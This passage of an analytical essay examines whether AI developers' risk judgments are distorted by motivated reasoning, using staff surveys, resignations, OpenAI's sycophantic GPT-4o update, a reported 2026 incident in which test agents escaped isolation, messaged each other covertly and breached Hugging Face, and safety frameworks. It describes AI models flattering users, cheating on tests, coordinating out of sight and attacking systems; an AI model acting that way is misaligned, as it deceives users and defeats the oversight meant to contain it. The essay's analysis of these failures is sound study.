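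Few researchers name extinction when asked what worries them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. About 3 percent named a threat to human existence as their main worry, compared with 11 percent who named malicious use. The 3 percent figure was much the same in industry as in academia. These answers do not conflict with researchers' estimates of extinction risk, since someone can put the risk at 10 percent and still worry more about misuse. But they suggest that the estimate a researcher gives when asked may have little influence on what that researcher worries about from day to day.

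### What company staff said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

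Comments from some signatories count against the idea that staff habitually overrate the technology. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock", even after three years of evaluating AI's abilities. Rahtz's colleague Stephanie Chan reported being repeatedly surprised by how fast AI advanced. People who had been exaggerating its progress to themselves should have been disappointed more often than surprised.

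Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the race would force companies to cut corners.

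Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. That is more alarming than the same figure in the AI Impacts surveys, where the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and, in its main wording, had no time limit. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called it "ridiculously high".

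About two weeks before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that many of his former colleagues are "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building".

Senior leaders also called for restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but the Trump administration rejected the idea, according to Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

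These people do not treat the danger as negligible, so simple denial does not describe them. They may not represent everyone at their companies, however, because worried employees had more reason to post. Several of the most outspoken worked in safety, which is likely to attract worried people. The 1,171 signatories are a broader group, but they only had to agree that the risk was real, and the companies employ many more people who did not sign. A proper test would promise confidentiality to a random sample of staff and ask them and outsiders with similar expertise the same question.

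In posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear elsewhere. If he is right, interviews with executives make denial look more common than it is.

A high estimate can still be too low. Someone who says 10 percent when the evidence supports 20 would sound alarmed, but would be underestimating the risk by more than the executive in the earlier worked example, who had real control over a 10 percent risk and came to believe it was 7.5 percent.

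Differences between the estimates of people who left AI companies and those who stayed are slight evidence that working there may make people more optimistic. Alexander mentions Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and later gave even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 and says about 80 percent. Hubinger and Nanda, who were still employed by AI companies, said "more than" or "at least" 10 percent. Staying in the job could make people less pessimistic, or the most pessimistic people could be more likely to leave. The estimates are few and hard to compare, because Hubinger and Nanda gave only a minimum and Christiano's estimate was for the period after AI reaches human level. Asking the same people shortly before they resign and again a year later would help to separate the two explanations.

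### One researcher's account of deceiving himself

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, has described his own past beliefs as motivated. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, he recalls playing down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe. He could not face the possibility of his life's work doing harm, so he was "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made this position too uncomfortable to maintain.

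He recalls that he did not believe the risk was zero, but told himself that any catastrophic danger was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. He describes his motive as attachment to his own work rather than money, which fits Thaler's results. His account also suggests that academics are not a neutral benchmark for company staff, since they too may have spent decades working on the technology.

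The letter is good evidence that an eminent researcher can come to see his own past safety judgment as self-serving, but weaker evidence that the judgment was self-serving. Bengio writes that AI turned out to be much more advanced than he "and many others in the field" had assumed, and an unbiased researcher who had made the same mistake would also have changed his mind when ChatGPT appeared. Memory is an unreliable way to tell whether bias or an ordinary mistake was responsible. The hired advisers in the valuation experiment could not tell at the time how much their role had swayed them, and people may be no better at judging this years later. Bengio is also trying to persuade readers who may be in the position he remembers being in, and describing his own self-deception lets him do so without accusing them.

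Bengio's recollection cannot show how common such motivated reasoning is. People who still believe the danger is remote will not describe their belief as motivated, even if it is, so only people who have changed their minds will offer this kind of testimony. Letters and emails from before 2022 would support his account better than his memory does if they showed him picking apart colleagues' warnings while accepting weak reassurances.

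### What a worried developer could still be too optimistic about

Whether it makes sense for a company to keep building AI depends more on how much stopping would change the danger than on how large the danger is. Suppose its leaders put the chance of extinction at 20 percent if they continue and 25 percent if they leave the field to less careful rivals. That difference gives them a strong reason to continue. If the true figure is 25 percent either way, that reason disappears, along with the comfort it gave them. A survey that covered only the likelihood of extinction would show that these leaders are very worried, but it would miss the belief behind their decision, which is that stopping would raise the risk.

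Optimism about one's own company would have this effect. Bengio writes that each American company believes it must get there first and claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. A researcher could ask staff at every company to estimate the chance of catastrophe if each company in turn were the first to build superintelligence. If each group rated its own employer the safest, at least some of them would be wrong, even if all of them were worried. But people probably choose to work for the company they already consider safest, and they know more about its precautions than about any other company's. The best subjects would therefore be people who move from one company to another, as Coxon did. If their ranking of the two companies reversed soon after the move, and they had learned nothing important, the reversal would show the effect of the new job.

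Hubinger's comments are not a clear case of motivated optimism. He believes that Anthropic, his company, is trying its best, but he also says it has no plan and is not clearly on track to find one. He is openly pessimistic about its progress, so if he is too optimistic about Anthropic, it must be about its intentions or its effect on the race.

Developers could also push the danger into the future, as Bengio remembers doing. This would be hard for Hubinger, who refers to the "next decade", and Coxon, who warns that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". But a team could sincerely expect a later system to cause a catastrophe and still assume that the one it is about to launch is safe. To detect this, someone would have to record in advance which abilities staff would consider dangerous and when they expected them. If the abilities arrived and staff then moved the threshold, while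 outsiders with the same evidence did not, hope would be a more likely explanation than honest revision. NASA's managers moved their limits for burnt seals in this way.

Fatalism offers a different kind of comfort. In a passage quoted by Bengio, Coxon told TIME that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at work. He said people had accepted that the race was happening and thought that "the best thing they can do is put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control. This contradicts the worked example, in which people who could do little about a danger stopped believing in it. Coxon's colleagues seem to have still believed in the danger but stopped thinking they could affect it. Believing this can relieve guilt, though not dread, much as ignorance relieved guilt for players in the experiments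 on moral wiggle room.

The belief that a slowdown is infeasible may also be accurate. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks companies and countries might find it harder to agree on a slowdown than the United States and the Soviet Union found it to agree on limits for nuclear weapons. People who sincerely hold this belief should welcome news that a slowdown is feasible, while people who need an excuse should find fault with the news or avoid hearing it. By this test, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* do not seem to be looking for an excuse, since they asked governments to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible. Staff who declined to sign might be more revealing, if researchers could find out why they declined.

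The remaining possibility requires no false belief. In Tan's model, two players race although both know how dangerous the race is, because each would rather lead than follow. Benton writes that many safety researchers are in the same bind. They think that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. One would expect developers who race despite knowing the danger to call for rules that bind everyone, and several of these companies' leaders have done so.

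Such calls commit a company to little while the government refuses to act on them. A company would be more convincing if it offered to slow down on the condition that named rivals did the same and outsiders checked, because it might then have to keep its word. Benton points out that companies agreeing to restrain themselves together would currently risk antitrust liability, so the lack of such an agreement does not prove that they don't want one.

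Even developers with accurate beliefs about AI could be racing because of distorted beliefs about their rivals. Coxon told Mills that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help justify pushing ahead. A developer who exaggerates a rival's speed or recklessness has a better excuse to move fast, so the convenient belief in this case is pessimistic. Coxon's remark is tentative and based on four months at Anthropic, but the claim would be fairly easy to check. Staff could privately forecast when rivals will release particular systems and what safeguards they will use, and researchers could later compare the forecasts with what happened. If staff usually predicted earlier releases and weaker safeguards than actually occurred, and outsiders did not, motivated reasoning would be part of the reason for the race.

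### The charge that warnings are marketing

Sceptics make the opposite accusation, that developers exaggerate the danger. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that some see companies' warnings as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful. Alexander describes two other versions of the accusation, that talk of extinction might distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism, or that it might persuade governments to let only a few well-connected companies build AI. All three versions would mean that developers publicly claim more risk than they believe in, whereas the German banks in the last section reported less risk than they apparently believed in.

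Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. The AI Impacts survey largely supports this, since most of its respondents had no company product to promote. It can't show that outsiders are equally concerned without a comparable survey of company staff, and one of Alexander's leading examples of an outsider, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, worked at Google until he quit in 2023 to speak about the danger. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the two groups being equally concerned. If so many people with nothing to sell see a serious risk, a company's employees can see it without a commercial motive.

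Alexander's second argument is that company leaders were worried about the risk before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about strategy with people concerned about superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told a podcast interviewer that he worked mainly on safety and hoped organisations developing AI could cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent an arms race. According to Hedley's account in The New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept asking instead how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley's memory is right, at least one executive focused on the business did not see the warnings as a way to help it.

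This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his concern to promote Anthropic. His concern predates the company, which points to selection by the tests set out at the start. The evidence is weaker on how Anthropic uses the concern now, because a person can sincerely believe a warning and also notice that it impresses customers. Alexander also argues that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", but that would not rule out such use, since companies can benefit from a warning without having planned to.

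Giving something up is better evidence of sincerity than a statement alone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, but nobody can offer him that trade. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff own none of their shares until they have stayed for six. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but accusing that company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise their value. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he risked losing $2 million in shares. These choices are good evidence that both men meant what they said, but not that the danger is as great as either man thinks.

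A company could still benefit from employees' sincere fear if it let them talk freely about future superintelligence but discouraged talk of present failures. An outsider could look for this by comparing the internal concerns staff may discuss in public with those the company keeps confidential.

### Motives for being worried

People who worry about AI can also have motives of their own. Someone who thinks that AI may decide humanity's future can find great meaning in working on it, and warnings can bring attention, as when Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Careers and institutions also come to depend on the danger. Bengio writes in his letter that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, and that he has "never been more confident" that there is a path to keeping AI under human control. His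 confidence may be justified, but it resembles the optimism he criticises in the companies, since each organisation believes most in its own plan.

Wanting to fit in with colleagues could make people sound worried at a company and sceptical at a university. Staff at the leading companies told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged conversations about AI improving itself. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one participant said that people who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These pressures could produce the split that the interviewers found, even if nobody on either side had looked closely at the evidence.

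Selection also affects estimates from people who are worried about AI. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, attendees estimated the risk at 50.5 percent on average, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chose to come. A reporter or politician who hears mainly from such people would think experts rate the risk higher than they do.

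Every position in this debate offers some psychological reward, so identifying the reward doesn't show whether the position is right. Someone could call an engineer's optimism a defence against guilt, a campaigner's alarm a search for importance, and an academic's doubt pride in not being fooled. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for their work on AI, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, but his arguments would be just as good or bad if he didn't run a company.

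The economic models give some reason to treat the two sides differently. Dread is unpleasant, so a person who plays down a danger gets relief, while a person who exaggerates it needs some other benefit, such as status or a sense of purpose. But for a full-time safety researcher that benefit may be large. Benton defends Hubinger on this point by noting that he had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before there was money to be made from language models. This rules out money as his original motive, but not status or a sense of purpose.

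Only a change in someone's stake can show whether that stake affects their judgment of the risk. A fellowship in AI safety could record every applicant's estimate of the risk, ask again a year later, and compare the applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. An AI company could do the same with applicants for engineering jobs. If the new safety fellows became more worried and the new engineers less worried, while the narrowly rejected applicants did not change, their work would have altered their beliefs. Researchers would still have to find out how much of the change came from what each group had learned. They could give both groups the same new evidence, half suggesting that the risk is high and half that it is low, and see whether each group accepted the half that suited its job.

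## Warnings before two OpenAI failures

An experiment like that would take at least a year. For now, some of the most detailed evidence about how staff at an AI company handled warnings comes from OpenAI's accounts of two failures. Before each failure, some staff had seen signs of trouble, but the company carried on.

### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behavior could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

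Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the update with the old version, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who spend time talking to each new model said that it "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly called it sycophantic.

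| Date in 2025 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Good automated tests, happy users, uneasy expert testers | OpenAI decides to launch |
| April 24–25 | None reported | OpenAI releases the update and starts monitoring it |
| April 27 | User feedback and internal signals show that the model is misbehaving | Staff change the model's standing instructions that night |
| April 28 | The same | OpenAI starts restoring the old version, which takes about a day |
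| April 29 | | OpenAI publishes a first explanation |
| May 2 | | OpenAI publishes a fuller review and calls the launch "the wrong call" |

OpenAI recalls asking whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". But users' thumbs-up ratings are subjective too, and in this case they were weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well in A/B tests, which OpenAI judges partly by the same ratings. None of the automated tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk "for a while".

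So OpenAI seems to have held the good news to a lower standard of proof than the bad news. That could be motivated reasoning, or OpenAI could have been following a general rule that measurements outweigh impressions. A launch where the testers were enthusiastic and the ratings were poor would help to tell these apart, but OpenAI has not described one. Trusting the ratings in that case too would mean its mistake was relying too much on numbers, while trusting the testers would mean it was favouring whichever evidence supported a launch.

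### What a careful reviewer would have believed

It is easy to give the testers too much credit because they turned out to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious flattery problem, and that 90 percent of flattering updates do well with users, compared with 70 percent of sound ones. A good A/B test result then raises the chance of a problem from 10 percent to 12.5 percent. If testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of flattering updates and 30 percent of sound ones, their unease raises it to about 22 percent. With numbers like these, a careful reviewer would still have thought the update was probably fine.

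If the testers felt uneasy about every update, a reviewer could learn nothing from their unease. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but it has not said how often testers had doubts about updates that caused no trouble.

Even a 22 percent chance of a serious problem would have justified a closer look. Staff could have asked the testers what felt wrong and tried a few questions likely to elicit flattery. OpenAI describes a choice between launching and withholding, and does not mention considering a short delay to investigate.

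Nobody seems to have had a duty to insist on one. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tracked problems such as deception, but mostly did not let them stop a release. The testers could say what they thought, but they had to persuade whoever made the decision. OpenAI has not named that person or group.

Honest error explains most of this, since OpenAI lacked the right test and misread the evidence it had. Clear-eyed risk-taking fits less well, because unhappy users hurt OpenAI itself and it began to reverse the update within three days of completing the release. But a company that had knowingly taken the risk might also have retreated once people complained. Motivated optimism could have played a part, because the people who worked on the update presumably wanted to believe they had done it well. But nobody recorded how confident they were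 before the launch, or compared their confidence with that of colleagues who had no part in the work. There is no evidence for or against selection. Assessing it would require knowing what the decision-makers believed before they joined OpenAI.

OpenAI's account was also written for the public. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Listening too closely to users is one of the less embarrassing reasons a company could give for releasing a bad product. Three days later, OpenAI volunteered that it had overruled its own testers. That admission is easier to believe because it was more embarrassing.

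### Sightings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network.

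OpenAI's staff first saw this more than six weeks before the attack. The dates below come from two documents the company published on the same day in August: its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response reported |
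| June 27 | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | An alert after heavy agent activity had put Artifactory out of service, and then evidence of administrator-level control | Responders took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
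| July 7 | None reported | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | None reported while agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
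| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face, blocked the test and began repairs |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6 the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. Yet on-call responders had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. As before the Challenger launch, the warning did not reach the people at the top, so denial cannot explain those leaders' inaction. Denial might explain why the people who saw the board did not pass the news on, or they may have believed that somebody else already had.

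The company also seems not to have known in mid-July that it was responsible. Willison notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Deliberate concealment is therefore unlikely to explain the delay between the attack and OpenAI's disclosure.

### The decision to let the test run

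The June 27 decision was the most revealing because staff had investigated and then chosen to continue. They had some good reasons to think the activity was harmless. A hacking test involves hacking, so it will set off alarms designed to catch hackers. Agents had also cheated on tests before. OpenAI reports that all current leading models do so, and that the vast majority of the cheating it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of software. According to The Decoder, the independent evaluator METR had documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies in which agents clearly acted against their developers' intentions.

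Those figures don't provide a false-alarm rate. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its responders had handled or how many turned out to be harmless. Even a record of 50 alerts, all harmless, would be consistent with about 6 percent of such alerts being serious. If only 2 percent were serious, pausing the test for a day would still be worthwhile if a missed breach would do more harm than losing 50 days of work.

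The responders had learned something that was not in the alert: agents that were meant to be isolated were communicating and using Artifactory to move through the network. A careful reviewer would probably not have predicted an attack on another company, but could have seen that the test's isolation had failed. That failure was a reason to stop the test, regardless of what the agents might do next.

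However, stopping the test may not have seemed like the safe choice. OpenAI runs these tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs. Pausing one delays that information, so someone could sincerely believe that letting it continue protected the public. That belief would also suit anyone who wanted to keep to the schedule. Nothing OpenAI has published shows whether the on-call staff held it or cared about the schedule.

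It is also unclear who decided to let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff "determined" that it did not need to stop, whereas OpenAI's report says they "advised" this. If they only advised, someone else should have made the decision, and OpenAI has not said who. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that staff had been unsure who had that authority.

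Staff might also have let the test run because they were tired or junior and had nobody to consult, rather than because hope distorted their judgment. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, the last just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

### Repairing the damage and restarting

Staff responded much more forcefully on July 5, when the agents had disabled a useful service. This resembles the finding in *The Perils of Agency* that developers are more eager to fix risks that threaten the product. But the evidence was also stronger, since responders now knew that someone had taken control of Artifactory.

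They treated the problem as a fault in the software. They closed the holes they had found, told the software's maker about the flaw and restarted hacking tests two days later. By then, different groups of staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, communicate in secret and move through the internal network. Together, these observations suggested that the agents would look for another way out, but nobody seems to have been responsible for combining them.

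OpenAI says it had tested its isolated environment before the incident. It does not say whether it checked, after the repairs, that agents could no longer escape. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Here too, OpenAI may have required less evidence for good news than for bad. It restarted the tests after closing a known hole, but three separate sightings had not prompted it to investigate the agents themselves.

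Honest error remains a strong explanation, because each group had only part of the evidence. Other companies made similar mistakes. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, states that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed cases in which their systems escaped from tests and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge. But these companies have the same commercial reasons for optimism as OpenAI, so their mistakes cannot rule out motivated optimism. A better comparison would be with security staff who had no stake in the tests and saw the same evidence without knowing the outcome.

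### The emails to executives

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report, describes a more general warning. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures.

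The employees had identified a real gap. OpenAI already ran automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The monitors covered many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations involved in the attack.

The executives gave the schedule as the reason for their answer. This suggests that they knowingly took a risk, since they apparently did not argue that the danger was small. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, takes that view and blames greed. But as far as the public accounts show, the Times has described the emails without publishing them in full, and an executive who thought the risk was negligible might also have answered by talking about deadlines. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how likely the executives privately thought an escape was.

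Hindsight is a problem here too, because reporters looked for warnings after the attack, and nobody has counted the emails in which employees warned of problems that never occurred. Still, these employees named a specific gap that executives could have checked, so their warning deserved more attention than a general complaint about safety.

According to 杨's summary, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Employees also told the Times that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions. It is unclear from the published accounts whether either received the emails.

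### Nobody outside has examined the staff's reasoning

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigate the incident. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why, and focused mostly on July 7 to 13. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) therefore does not explain why staff who saw the message board in May did not raise the alarm, or why on-call staff let the test continue in June.

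Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI had so much at stake, yet chose its own investigators and what they could see. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and reported no important redactions beyond those they noted, but they addressed a narrow question, and even a candid answer to it does not settle the wider one.

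OpenAI's own report doesn't help establish motive either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The company was also inconsistent about how much it was at fault. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have". By writing "should have", OpenAI accepted that staff ought to have acted, whereas "could have" implies that the failure was visible only in hindsight.

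OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is itself open to hindsight bias, because OpenAI's staff used what they learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it had an advantage that no monitor could have had in July. Testing the monitors OpenAI had in June on the same records would provide better evidence.

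To understand motive, an investigator would need staff messages from May 26 and June 27, and interviews about what staff thought the activity was and who they thought should deal with it. Jokes about the board in those messages would suggest that staff had got used to such behaviour. Worries that a pause would delay a launch would point to pressure or motivated reasoning, and an estimate of the danger written at the time would help to distinguish between the two.

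People who could supply some of this may now be less willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI was in a public dispute over firing safety staff who had helped investigate the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three of the former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and that the company answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Colleagues who suspect that OpenAI punished people for bringing bad news could keep future warnings to themselves, though the dispute does not establish that it did.

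### What OpenAI changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if users' ratings looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early and said it would announce even subtle changes. These steps directly address the mistake of April 2025, because testers' doubts could now stop a release.

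The new rules did little to prevent the mistakes of 2026. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody had to argue at a launch meeting that it was safe. Staff could run it for weeks without making a safety judgment the rules covered.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June 27, when staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

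On July 19, responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert, and most of the damage that OpenAI lists for that day happened in between, which suggests how much the rule could matter. But the rule applies only if the system classes an alert as severe, and staff who want a run to continue could still persuade themselves that an alarm is false. OpenAI alerts safety and security staff as well as researchers, which should make this harder. Publishing the number of alerts, pauses and false alarms would show whether the rule was working and supply the false-alarm rate missing for June.

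OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond and who can approve a restart. The rules would address the failure to pass on the sightings in May and June.

OpenAI's reorganisation of safety work is harder to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. In favour of the change, the article notes that warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them. Assessors who sit beside the engineers might have heard about the message board sooner. But they may also come to favour the product team's side, as the hired advisers did, and take problems less seriously.

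## Rules written before the decision: company safety frameworks

In both OpenAI failures, staff had to work out what a warning meant while a launch or a test was already under way. In a safety framework, a company decides part of this in advance by setting out which dangerous abilities in a model will trigger which safeguards, or a halt. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

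### Deciding before the answer is costly

In the motorcycle experiment, people who made their predictions before learning which side they were on had no side to favour. A company that sets a limit before testing a model is in a similar position, because nobody yet knows whether the limit will interfere with a launch. If the model then exceeds the limit, a team that wants to launch it has to argue that its own company's rule is wrong, which is harder than arguing that an ambiguous result is fine. Engelmann and colleagues found that people deceived themselves less when the evidence was clear, but that paying them more for accuracy mostly didn't help. A clear limit should therefore help more than another reminder to be careful.

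Writing a safety rule before the decision removes only the bias that depends on a particular result. The people who write the rule still own shares in the company, and they know that a strict limit is more likely to cause trouble than a loose one.

Optimism can also lead company leaders to write a stricter rule than they will later want. Leaders who are sure that their safeguards will be ready in time expect to lose nothing by promising to halt if they aren't. If the safeguards are late, keeping the promise means halting, and the leaders may prefer to rewrite it.

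Any judgment that the rule leaves open also allows optimism to affect the outcome. Suppose a model is dangerous enough to require a halt, but the company must first agree that the test was valid, the model crossed the limit, the existing safeguards are too weak, and rivals' conduct doesn't change the answer. If staff wrongly reach the convenient conclusion 20 percent of the time at each step (an invented figure), and their errors are independent, the company will halt in only 41 percent of such cases.

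### Anthropic's promise to stop

The first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of ability and the safeguards needed at each. As the think tank GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The policy affected a launch in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the policy's level 3 safeguards. These included tighter security against theft of the model and extra protection against its use in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. It thus required proof of safety, whereas Thiokol's engineers had been asked for proof of danger. Because Anthropic still launched the model, the case shows a company accepting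 extra expense and inconvenience but not giving up a product.

The timing of a rule change makes the case less reassuring. A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on May 14, eight days before the launch. It narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before having to meet it. The old standard may have been unrealistic, but the change would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

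A much larger revision, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on February 24, 2026.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic will not train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm | Anthropic will delay if its leaders think it is ahead in the AI race and the risk of catastrophe is significant |
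| Status of the strictest safeguards | Conditions on Anthropic's own work | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Main documents | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | A safety roadmap and risk reports, with provision for external review |

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of experience had shown the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also argued that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

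Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he found the change understandable but worried about losing the fixed limits. He warned that without them, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. NASA's managers similarly got used to burnt seals, although they had formal limits and kept moving them.

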